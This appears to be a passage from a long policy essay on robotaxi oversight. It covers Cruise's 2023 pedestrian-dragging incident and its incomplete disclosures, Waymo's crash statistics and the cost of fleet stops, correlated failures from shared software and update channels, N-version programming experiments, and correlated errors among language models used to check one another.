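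Cruise's written disclosures were worse. It sent NHTSA the full video that same day, but left the dragging out of the report it filed that day and another filed ten days after the crash. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. Its press staff also told them that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, and kept saying so for hours after senior managers had learned otherwise.

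Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and it noted that sending NHTSA the video made little sense as part of a cover-up. But employees told the firm, secondhand, that a colleague was relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

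The argument about evidence would hold even if every omission had been an honest mistake. Cruise had the recordings and an analysis of them within a day, while it was asking the DMV to let it expand. The state had to rely on Cruise to explain what had happened, or on someone else to notice.

### The suspension and the end of Cruise

The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds: the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation, public safety required an immediate suspension, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and an act or omission of the company had made its testing an unreasonable risk. In the order for the testing permit, the department identified the omission as Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover.

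Cruise could still test its cars with a driver on board. To get its driverless permits back, it had to submit an analysis of the cause, show that it had tested its changes, and explain why it hadn't shared complete data at the start. The Public Utilities Commission also quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers.

Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other market, and on 2 November it filed the recall. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Eleven employees who had some part in the briefings also left, and in December the company cut 24% of its staff. The woman survived with severe injuries, and Cruise reportedly agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million.

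The penalties for withholding information came later and were small for a company of GM's size. In January 2024 Cruise faced a possible state fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000 (Fortune, 2024). That September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). The federal criminal case added a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

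GM then gave up on robotaxis. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, its *ODI Resume* (2025) recorded that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its driving software was running on public roads. The suspension had left the company able to return, so GM's exit was a business decision. But more than a year of disruption and lost trust must have made staying less attractive.

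### The defect and the withheld information

Cruise was able to repair the defect without the state's help. By the time it filed the recall, a month after the crash, it had developed an update that would have kept the car still on 2 October and had installed it on the cars it was testing with drivers. If the faulty software had been the only problem, the case for an outside authority would be fairly weak, because a careful operator could have taken its own fleet off the road on 3 October, installed the fix when it was ready, and resumed service.

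On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data didn't justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars in California kept running for another three weeks.

Cruise later estimated that the risk of continuing had been limited, with at most about a one-in-ten chance of another such crash in a million miles of driving. But it didn't finish reviewing how the fault could recur until 23 October, so Vogt and West chose to continue before anyone had estimated the risk. The national pause isn't good evidence that Cruise would have stopped on its own, since the company gave the DMV's decision as one of its reasons for pausing.

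This still shows only that one company's leaders made a poor decision. Koopman thinks a company should stop its fleet as a reflex after an accident like this one. Some companies do act quickly, as Waymo did with its freeway driving in May 2026. Outside authority is a useful backstop for defects, but how much the public needs it depends on how good the operators are.

No software update can stop a company from withholding information, and a company can't act as the check on its own honesty. Somebody outside has to be able to demand the footage and penalize the company for withholding it, but doesn't necessarily need the power to stop the fleet. A rule that sent crash recordings straight to the regulator would have solved much of the problem in this case, and a large fine might have too. The difficulty is timing, since the federal penalties came about a year or more after the crash, while the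 suspension came 22 days after it.

Koopman suggests that the DMV may have suspended Cruise's permits more because it felt duped than because of the crash. If he is right, Cruise might have kept its permits by describing the dragging plainly on 3 October, even with the defect still in every car. The suspension would then look more like a punishment than a safety measure.

### One collision, one whole fleet

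On the morning of 24 October, Vogt phoned the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, to try to prevent the suspension. By his own account, he asked whether the state really wanted to suspend a permit over a "human led accident".

That description leaves out the dragging, but the objection has a better version. By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The fault arose only in rare circumstances, and a narrower order could have dealt with it. The DMV might, for example, have let the cars keep operating on condition that they stayed stopped after any collision until remote staff had checked the scene. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. Instead, the state took every driverless Cruise car in California off the road, including cars that were driving properly at the time.

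The California DMV said it couldn't tell whether a narrower order would be enough. It wrote in its order that driverless operation posed an unreasonable risk until it could determine whether the vehicles were safe, and that Cruise's omission "hinders the ability of the department" to do so. A single crash could result from a fault that injures someone every hundred million miles or from one that does so every hundred thousand. To tell which, a regulator needs the operator's driving data and simulations, and must be able to trust them.

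The dates don't fully fit this answer. The department had the full video on 13 October and let the cars run for another 11 days, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. But the video showed only what one car did, not how often others would do the same. Even Cruise had no estimate of that until 26 October, two days after the suspension, when it arrived at a figure of one crash every 10 million to 100 million miles.

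Later findings give some support to both sides. Under its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise had to state that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports, and it had amended four of them to add necessary details about the driving system's role. The DMV's distrust was reasonable, since the incomplete reporting involved more than one incident. But when NHTSA reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, it found only five collisions, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. This record doesn't suggest that the fleet routinely endangered pedestrians. However, the DMV had to decide after three weeks, whereas NHTSA took 15 months to complete its investigation.

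## The view that operators should fix faults and keep the fleet running

Robotaxi companies argue that they should normally fix a fault by updating the software while the cars keep running. The operator sees the fault first, can reach every car within days, and will lose riders and permits if it is careless. Stopping the fleet also sends many of its passengers back to human drivers, and researchers who have compared crash records mostly find that human drivers are more dangerous.

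### What the operator knows and what it can lose

An operator has recordings from its whole fleet, so its engineers can compare an odd event in Phoenix with thousands of ordinary moments elsewhere. Regulators have much less data. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. David Harkey, president of the institute, a research body funded by American insurers, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

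A regulator with so little data could easily stop a fleet without good reason. But lawmakers could fix much of that problem by requiring companies to report their mileage, so the lack of data is a poor reason to leave the decision to operators permanently.

Operators also write the accounts in the crash reports that regulators do receive. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify these accounts and checked the results against other fields on the same forms. Based on the point of contact, the automated car appeared to have struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang thinks the operators' framing affected the model's classifications. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the written account didn't mention the airbag.

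The claim that operators can update a fleet quickly is easier to accept than the claim that the new version will cure the fault. Waymo's school-bus correction reached the whole fleet in 12 days, and its limits on flooded roads were in place within a day.

Carelessness can be expensive, which gives operators an incentive to fix faults. General Motors gave up on Cruise a little over a year after California suspended its permits. In November 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides outside California too, to "evaluate our performance", as Paoletto reported, but only after California had acted. The pause was also fairly cheap for Waymo, which offered freeway rides in just five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto.

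An operator can fear losing its permit only if someone has the power to revoke it. The argument from incentives is therefore a reason for regulators to use that power rarely, but not a reason to abolish it.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had about 180 crashes that injured somebody, or 0.67 per million miles. Average human drivers would have had a little over 1,000 on the same streets, or 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo had 82% fewer. Human drivers would have had 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and Waymo had about three, or 95% fewer.

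Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human rate comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. Drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% would fall to about 74%, though this probably understates the difference because Waymo has to report every injury crash.

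Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed papers. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as Jang notes.

In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. They read accounts of individual crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure for the reduction.

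The comparison group includes people in old cars, which might make Waymo look safer than it is. A study of insurance claims, which the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, suggests that this effect is small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results, which cover 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

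A more serious complication is that a robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has a driver. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo has a good reply: airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and it reports that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. The empty seats are also a real benefit to weigh in deciding whether to stop the fleet, because a human driver who takes over the trip can get hurt.

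Other drivers probably caused many of the remaining crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers. The software may therefore cause only a small part of the 0.67 crashes per million miles, and a defect would have to increase that part many times over for the fleet's crash rate to reach the human rate.

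### The cost of a full stop

Let *h* be the number of injury crashes human drivers have per million miles. A healthy fleet has 0.18*h*, and a defect multiplies that by *k*. If the defective fleet keeps running, it has 0.18*hk*. If it stops, human drivers take over a share *s* of each million miles it would have driven and have *sh* injury crashes.

Stopping the fleet reduces injury crashes only if 0.18*hk* is greater than *sh*. The human rate cancels out, which leaves:

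*k* > *s* / 0.18

If human drivers replace every mile the fleet would have driven, a full stop helps only if the defect has made the fleet more than 5.6 times as dangerous as it was before. The threshold falls to 2.8 times if they replace half the miles.

The threshold depends a good deal on the place and on what counts as a crash. Rows below marked 2026 use Waymo's own figures through June 2026, and the others use IIHS figures for 2021 to 2024.

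| Type of crash and place | Fleet's rate as a share of the human rate | Threshold if humans drive all the lost miles | Threshold if they drive half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, all cities (2026) | 0.18 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Injury, San Francisco (2026) | 0.10 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Injury, Los Angeles (2026) | 0.35 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Serious injury or death, all cities (2026) | 0.05 | 19 | 9.7 |
| Injury, all cities (2021–2024) | 0.19 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
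| Reportable to police, all cities (2021–2024) | 0.32 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Reportable to police, San Francisco (2021–2024) | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A threshold below 1 means that stopping even a healthy fleet would reduce crashes of that type. San Francisco has the highest threshold for injury crashes and the lowest for reportable crashes, which include many minor collisions. Its injury threshold is high partly because Waymo estimates the injury crash rate for human drivers there at 6.71 per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rate is only slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles.

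Nobody has a good figure for *s*. Some stranded passengers would take a bus, walk or stay at home, which lowers *s*. Empty mileage lowers it too, because people who drive their own cars don't add the empty miles a driverless car covers to pick them up. Jang found no passenger on board in 52% of driverless crashes. If the cars are empty for a similar share of their mileage, *s* could be close to a half even if every passenger drove instead. Passengers who switched to Uber would raise *s*, because Uber drivers also cover empty miles.

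The replacement drivers may not be average either. If ride-hailing drivers have a third fewer injury crashes than other drivers, the threshold for a complete switch falls from 5.6 to 3.7. Late at night the threshold could rise instead, because human crash rates are higher then and some passengers have presumably been drinking.

Streetsblog NYC (2026) raises a related worry, that robotaxis might add so much driving that crashes go up even if every mile is safer. Waymo answers that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. But injury crashes would rise if more than 82% of *Waymo's own* miles were ones that humans wouldn't otherwise have driven (*s* below 0.18). This still seems unlikely for a taxi service, but it would take much less added driving than an 80% increase in a whole city's traffic.

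Earlier in 2026, when its fleet was driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. This assumes humans would otherwise have driven every mile. On the same assumption, a day without the fleet would lead to nearly two more injury crashes across the country, and a month would lead to about 53. The operators' argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended suspension than against a stop of a day or two while engineers look for the fault.

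### What the average can't show

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, doubts that Waymo's past record can settle the matter. He told Fortune that the company's software and vehicles keep changing, so the technology on the road today may differ from what drove many of the miles in that record (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

In its published response to this sort of objection, Waymo says that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. The figures give this response some support. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at about 170 million miles and still 82% at 271 million, so the newest 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the older ones.

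But Waymo's cars had the school-bus fault for part of this period, and it didn't affect the injury figures because the cars didn't hit anyone. An average over all driving can stay excellent even when the cars do something dangerous in one rare situation. Waymo judges each new release in a separate review before deploying it, and the release with the school-bus fault passed that review.

Crash counts would expose some defects quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo should have about three injury crashes a week. A defect that made the fleet 5.6 times as dangerous would raise that to 15, and the company would notice within days. Serious injuries are much rarer, at about one every five months. A defect that multiplied them by 19 would cause roughly one every eight days, so it could take several weeks, and several serious injuries, to be sure of the pattern.

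The fault that made a Cruise car drag a woman along a street in 2023 is a hard case for both sides. Cruise estimated that it would cause another such collision once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers are involved in a serious-injury crash about once in every 5 million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark. Even at the worst end of Cruise's estimate, a fleet with this fault that was otherwise as safe as Waymo's would have only about half as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over the same distance. At that rate, stopping the whole fleet would leave the number of serious-injury crashes unchanged if humans drove half the miles it would have driven, and would increase the number if they drove them all.

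This result depends on a figure that Cruise produced itself, and only after the suspension. A regulator usually has no reliable value for *k* while it is deciding, and the average of the possible values matters more than the most likely one. If officials think there is a 90% chance that a fault has made no difference to injuries and a 10% chance that it has multiplied them by 50, the expected multiplier is 5.9, just enough to justify a full stop even if humans drive all the lost miles. A small chance of a terrible defect can therefore outweigh a very good record, at least until analysis rules out the defect.

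Reimer also thinks matching human drivers isn't enough. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he said. If that means ten times safer, Waymo meets the standard for serious injuries, where it is about 19 times safer, but not for injuries in general, where it is 5.6 times safer. The serious-injury figure is less certain because it rests on only three crashes. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

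People who share Reimer's standard will also do the calculation differently. If someone thinks an injury from a defective robotaxi is five times as bad as one from an ordinary human error, perhaps because a company knew about the defect and left the cars running, the threshold falls from 5.6 to 1.1, and almost any defect would justify a stop. The calculation can't show whether that weighting is right. In reply to people who want to wait for perfect cars, Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which putting slightly safer cars on the road early prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That result supports weighting the injuries equally only for people who already care about the total number of injuries and not about who caused them.

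Reimer also objects to the word "autonomous", because "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes". Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The staff's help doesn't affect the crash comparison, because the record already includes it. But the cars and the staff achieved the 82% together, and it might not hold on a day when too few people were on duty.

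### Stopping only the dangerous part

The calculation so far assumes that the whole fleet either stops or keeps running. Most of the faults in Waymo's record occurred in particular places, such as flooded roads or freeway construction zones, and an authority or the operator can suspend service in those places and keep the rest running.

Suppose a defect makes the cars 20 times as dangerous on one kind of road, which accounts for 5% of their miles, and has no effect elsewhere. The fleet is then only about twice as dangerous as before, well under the threshold of 5.6. If the whole fleet keeps running, there are 1.3 injury crashes per million miles. If it stops and humans drive all its miles, there are 3.8. If the cars stay off the dangerous roads and humans drive only those miles, the rate is about 0.8, the lowest of the three. This simple calculation assumes that human drivers have the same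 crash rate on every kind of road, and that robotaxis without the defect do too.

Regulators have moved in this direction too. In its proposed rules, the California DMV (2025) sought "incremental enforcement measures" for incidents that didn't require a full suspension. San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department supported that change in a joint comment (SFMTA, 2025), even though the city had complained about robotaxis for years.

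Operators don't always accept even a narrow restriction. In November 2025 the Austin school district had video of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. According to the district's letter, one recording showed a car driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, for four hours in the morning and another four in the afternoon or evening. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to a district official cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

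Waymo believed its update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, though the district reported further violations after the company announced the update. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also pointed out that the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That is a fair answer to somebody who wants the whole fleet gone, but it doesn't really answer the district, because a figure for all pedestrians on all streets is very weak evidence about the safety of children getting off a bus.

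According to Waymo's figures for Austin, the break would have led to about 2.7 more injury crashes for every million miles handed back to human drivers. But the service could still have run for the other 16 hours of the day and at weekends. One of the videos showed a child in the road, and there was no independent evidence that the update worked, so the district's request looks reasonable, at least for the few weeks it would have taken to check.

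The safety record is even less useful for judging California's freeway restriction of November 2026, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles. Nobody can therefore use the 82% in the formula to show that the restriction does more harm than good. The restriction also sends fewer people back to human drivers than a full stop would, since passengers can still take a Waymo by a slower route. Sataua reports that the service still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The slower route carries some risk of its own, because city streets generally have more crashes per mile than freeways.

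Waymo stressed that the latest incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. Even if one in five such entries ended in a collision, three entries would pass without one about half the time. The state also had to consider the May events, and the cars had kept entering work zones after Waymo's corrections. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect the evidence it needs to get the restriction lifted without sending empty cars or paying passengers into construction zones.

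## The view that shared software and central control are the danger

Operators who want to fix faults while the fleet keeps running depend on a network that reaches every car. Some security researchers think the real problem is that all the cars are connected to this network and run the same software. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the classic case for this view when Microsoft Windows ran on nearly all home and office computers.

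Geer and colleagues base their argument on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A hospital with a backup generator can survive a random breakdown of the main one. But a backup computer does not protect against a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, if both computers have the flaw that the worm exploits. The backup would have to be a different kind of computer. They therefore propose that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a critical industry or in government.

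A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the paper, which is a reason to read it with some care. But the authors wrote that their comments would apply to any company with similar dominance, and their argument doesn't depend on which company is dominant.

In 2003, the Slammer worm could exploit a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier because many computer owners had never installed the patch. A robotaxi operator, by contrast, can patch every car itself, but this requires a channel through which one company can change thousands of vehicles, and that channel can fail too.

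### Shared flaws, shared services and shared channels

A shared flaw tends to cause failures one by one or in small groups, as different cars meet the conditions that trigger it, so the operator has a chance to react after the first. Running different software in different cars reduces the number that have the flaw.

The loss of a shared service, such as dispatch or a mobile network, can affect every car that depends on it within minutes. An overload like the one during the San Francisco power cut can do the same. A city with four robotaxi companies would have some protection against shared flaws but very little against the loss of a mobile network that all four use. The remedies are spare capacity, separate services for separate regions, and cars that can manage on their own for a while.

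Worse, the channel for updates and commands can introduce a fault into cars that had none, whether through an honest mistake or an intruder. The main protections are staged rollouts and strict limits on who can send what, and an operator needs them however good its driving software is.

People often call both shared software and central control "monoculture", which makes it easy to choose the wrong remedy. Geer and colleagues' limit of one half, for instance, mainly addresses shared flaws.

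### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose a fleet has *N* cars, and each car has a probability *p* of failing on a given day, for example by stopping in traffic so that somebody has to retrieve it. On average, *Np* cars fail each day, whether or not the failures are related.

The correlation *r* between any two cars describes how closely their failures go together. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. Each car adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the daily number of failures, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of cars adds *rp*(1 − *p*). The total is:

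Variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

In a fleet of 4,000 cars, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, an average of four cars fail per day for any value of *r*. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures how far a day typically departs from that average, varies greatly with *r*. The last column of the table shows results for the same cars divided among four systems of 1,000 cars each that fail independently.

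| Correlation between cars on the same system | Average failures a day | Standard deviation, one system of 4,000 | Standard deviation, four systems of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 126 | 63 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the standard deviation of daily failures by 20 in a fleet of 4,000 cars, because the fleet has millions of pairs of cars. That correlation could describe a fleet that has no failures on 99 days out of 100 and loses about 400 cars on the other day. It could also describe a fleet that has three or four scattered failures on nearly every day and loses all 4,000 cars at once about every 27 years. The two fleets have the same average and almost exactly the same standard deviation. An operator that has gone five years without losing the whole fleet could easily have the second kind and not know.

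If a fleet of the first kind runs on one system, about 400 cars fail together on roughly one day in 100. If it is split among four independent systems, each fails about as often as the single system would, so around 100 cars fail together on roughly one day in 25.

That is an improvement for some kinds of harm but not others. If recovery crews can clear 150 cars before the evening rush, they can deal with 100 stopped cars but not 400, so the four systems are clearly better. But if each failure is a separate crash that injures one person, the same number of people get hurt over the year either way. Correlation matters most for stranded cars and blocked streets, where the harm grows faster than the number of cars, and much less for a fault like the one in Cruise's cars, which was likely to hurt one pedestrian at a time.

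Geer and colleagues wrote that their 50% cap would "moot monoculture risk". If failures have a correlation of 0.1 between cars in the same system, the number of failed cars has a standard deviation of 28 for two independent systems of 2,000 cars each, compared with 40 for one system of 4,000. That is a useful reduction, but 2,000 cars can still fail at once.

The calculation also assumes that all four systems are equally reliable. If three newcomers had twice Waymo's failure rate, the average would rise from four failures a day to seven. A regulator that forced a market to diversify could end up with more failures in total, even if there were fewer on the worst days.

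### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known failure of an update channel was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to Windows computers running Falcon, its intrusion-detection software. The file, which described patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for, referred to 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed.

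CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automated tool, but a bug in the tool let it pass. The company released new versions of Falcon in stages, but it sent files of this kind to everyone at once. Even customers who had chosen to stay on an older version received the file.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. A bad update can therefore prevent a machine from downloading the fix.

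Microsoft estimated that the affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. A 50% cap on any one product's share would have made no difference, because the damage came from where those computers were. The same would be true of a robotaxi fleet that made up a tiny share of a city's cars but had most of its vehicles on a few central streets.

Robotaxi operators also make quick changes without releasing a new software version, such as Waymo's limits on flood-prone roads. Phasing in those limits over several days would have left cars driving towards floodwater. But a mistaken map or weather limit could presumably spread as fast as a correct one. An assessment of an operator should therefore cover how it tests these changes as well as how it approves major releases.

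### The outages of November 2026

A run of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency revived the subject. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in the same period, but that was an intrusion, not an outage.

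The connection with AI is only partly established. AI tools are finding more flaws in existing software, and organisations are hurrying to patch them before attackers can use them, but a hurried patch can break something else. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. Nobody has shown that AI-driven patching caused the whole series of outages. The New York Times' *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026) makes a forecast that may well be right, but it doesn't establish what happened in November.

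Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, calls the absence of an attack "the scary part". For a robotaxi operator, the more practical worry is that hurried patching undermines staged rollouts. If a security flaw becomes public, every car still waiting for the patch is exposed, so the operator has a strong reason to send it to all of them at once. A mistake in the patch would then do the most damage. Geer and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2003, when Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days. Some careful users delayed installing patches until they could check that they wouldn't cause worse problems than the flaws they fixed.

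### An intruder in the channel

Cars and computers usually accept an update only if it has the maker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature stops an outsider from posing as the maker, but it doesn't help if an intruder gets into the maker's systems and changes the software before the maker signs it. Intruders did this to the American software company SolarWinds in 2020, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the altered product.

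Requiring two people to approve each release makes it harder for an intruder to send out a harmful one. A staged rollout helps only if the damage shows up early, and an intruder may delay it until the release has reached the whole fleet. The strongest protection is a limit inside the car that no remote message can override. Waymo's cars can reject proposals from its remote-assistance service, while Tesla's remote staff can drive the car, so someone who seized Waymo's service would have less power than someone who seized Tesla's.

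The stop command involves a difficult tradeoff between security and speed. If one employee can stop the whole fleet, an angry employee or someone with a stolen password could too. If the command needs three approvals, it may come too late in a real emergency. A false stop is less dangerous than a false instruction to accelerate, but it could still block a city's streets.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that the authority to halt an automated system has to sit outside that system, because an intruder who controls the system also controls every check that runs on it. Ghanem is writing about software security, but the point applies to fleets. If stop commands use the same servers and staff accounts as updates, an operator could lose both together. A separate path for stop commands would avoid this, but it would also need defending. It would be safer if it could only stop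 cars, so that an intruder who took control of it couldn't drive them.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Using different programs fully protects against shared flaws only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a well-known 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

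Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected by chance from their individual failure rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone.

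Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of the attacks misstated what they had done. They had concluded that diversity gives less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, and that engineers should be careful with it where lives are at stake, but they had not rejected it.

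Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separate versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. Two robotaxi companies might each have a fault that injures someone once in ten million miles, and nobody could drive enough miles to learn how often the two faults coincide.

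Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same task to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The researchers combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the trial cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the agents made the same mistake when asked for the smallest circle that encloses three points. They computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

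The researchers then let programs vote in groups of three. Average failures fell from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for the method. The gain for a typical program is smaller, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The average for the other 47 is about 173. Voting protects very well against one bad program, but it does little about an error that most of the voters make. The worst groups still failed 419 times because a majority of their members shared the same mistake.

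Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Single programs that had passed a basic check solved 88% of the problems completely, and votes among five solved 91%. This gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

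Oddly, the groups from a single model were right more often, at 94%, presumably because the stronger models supplied more of the programs that passed the check. These groups gained little from voting, but they also had less room to improve. The same could easily be true of robotaxis, where one excellent system might fail less often than a mixture of good and mediocre ones.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for driving, because a mature fleet has already dealt with the easy cases and most of those that remain are unusual.

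The earlier calculation can take this overlap into account. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 between cars on the same system and 0.05 between cars on different ones. Four systems of 1,000 cars then have a standard deviation of about 32 failures a day, compared with 20 if the systems were fully independent and 40 if all the cars shared a single system. The 0.05 is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measurement for rival robotaxis.

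Diversity can also work inside one machine. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the signals turned red if the programs' outputs differed. A robotaxi could likewise slow down or stop when two onboard programs produce conflicting results about the road ahead. This would catch faults that only one program has. But if both programs came from one operator over one channel, the fleet would still be exposed to a bad update or a stolen password.

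### Shared errors across language models

AI models built by different companies might still have the same blind spots. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three leaned towards predicting that events would happen.

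These models are old by late 2026. The figure also probably overstates how alike they were, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who cautiously answer 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither has a particular blind spot. The models' shared lean is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro found no clear sign that the bias had spread to human forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule that out.

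Better models may not be more diverse. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable. This matters when one model checks another's work. Ghanem describes the risk with a formula in which *b* is the chance that the builder makes a particular kind of mistake in a given situation and *t* is the chance that the tester misses it:

Chance that a mistake escapes = (average of *b*) × (average of *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

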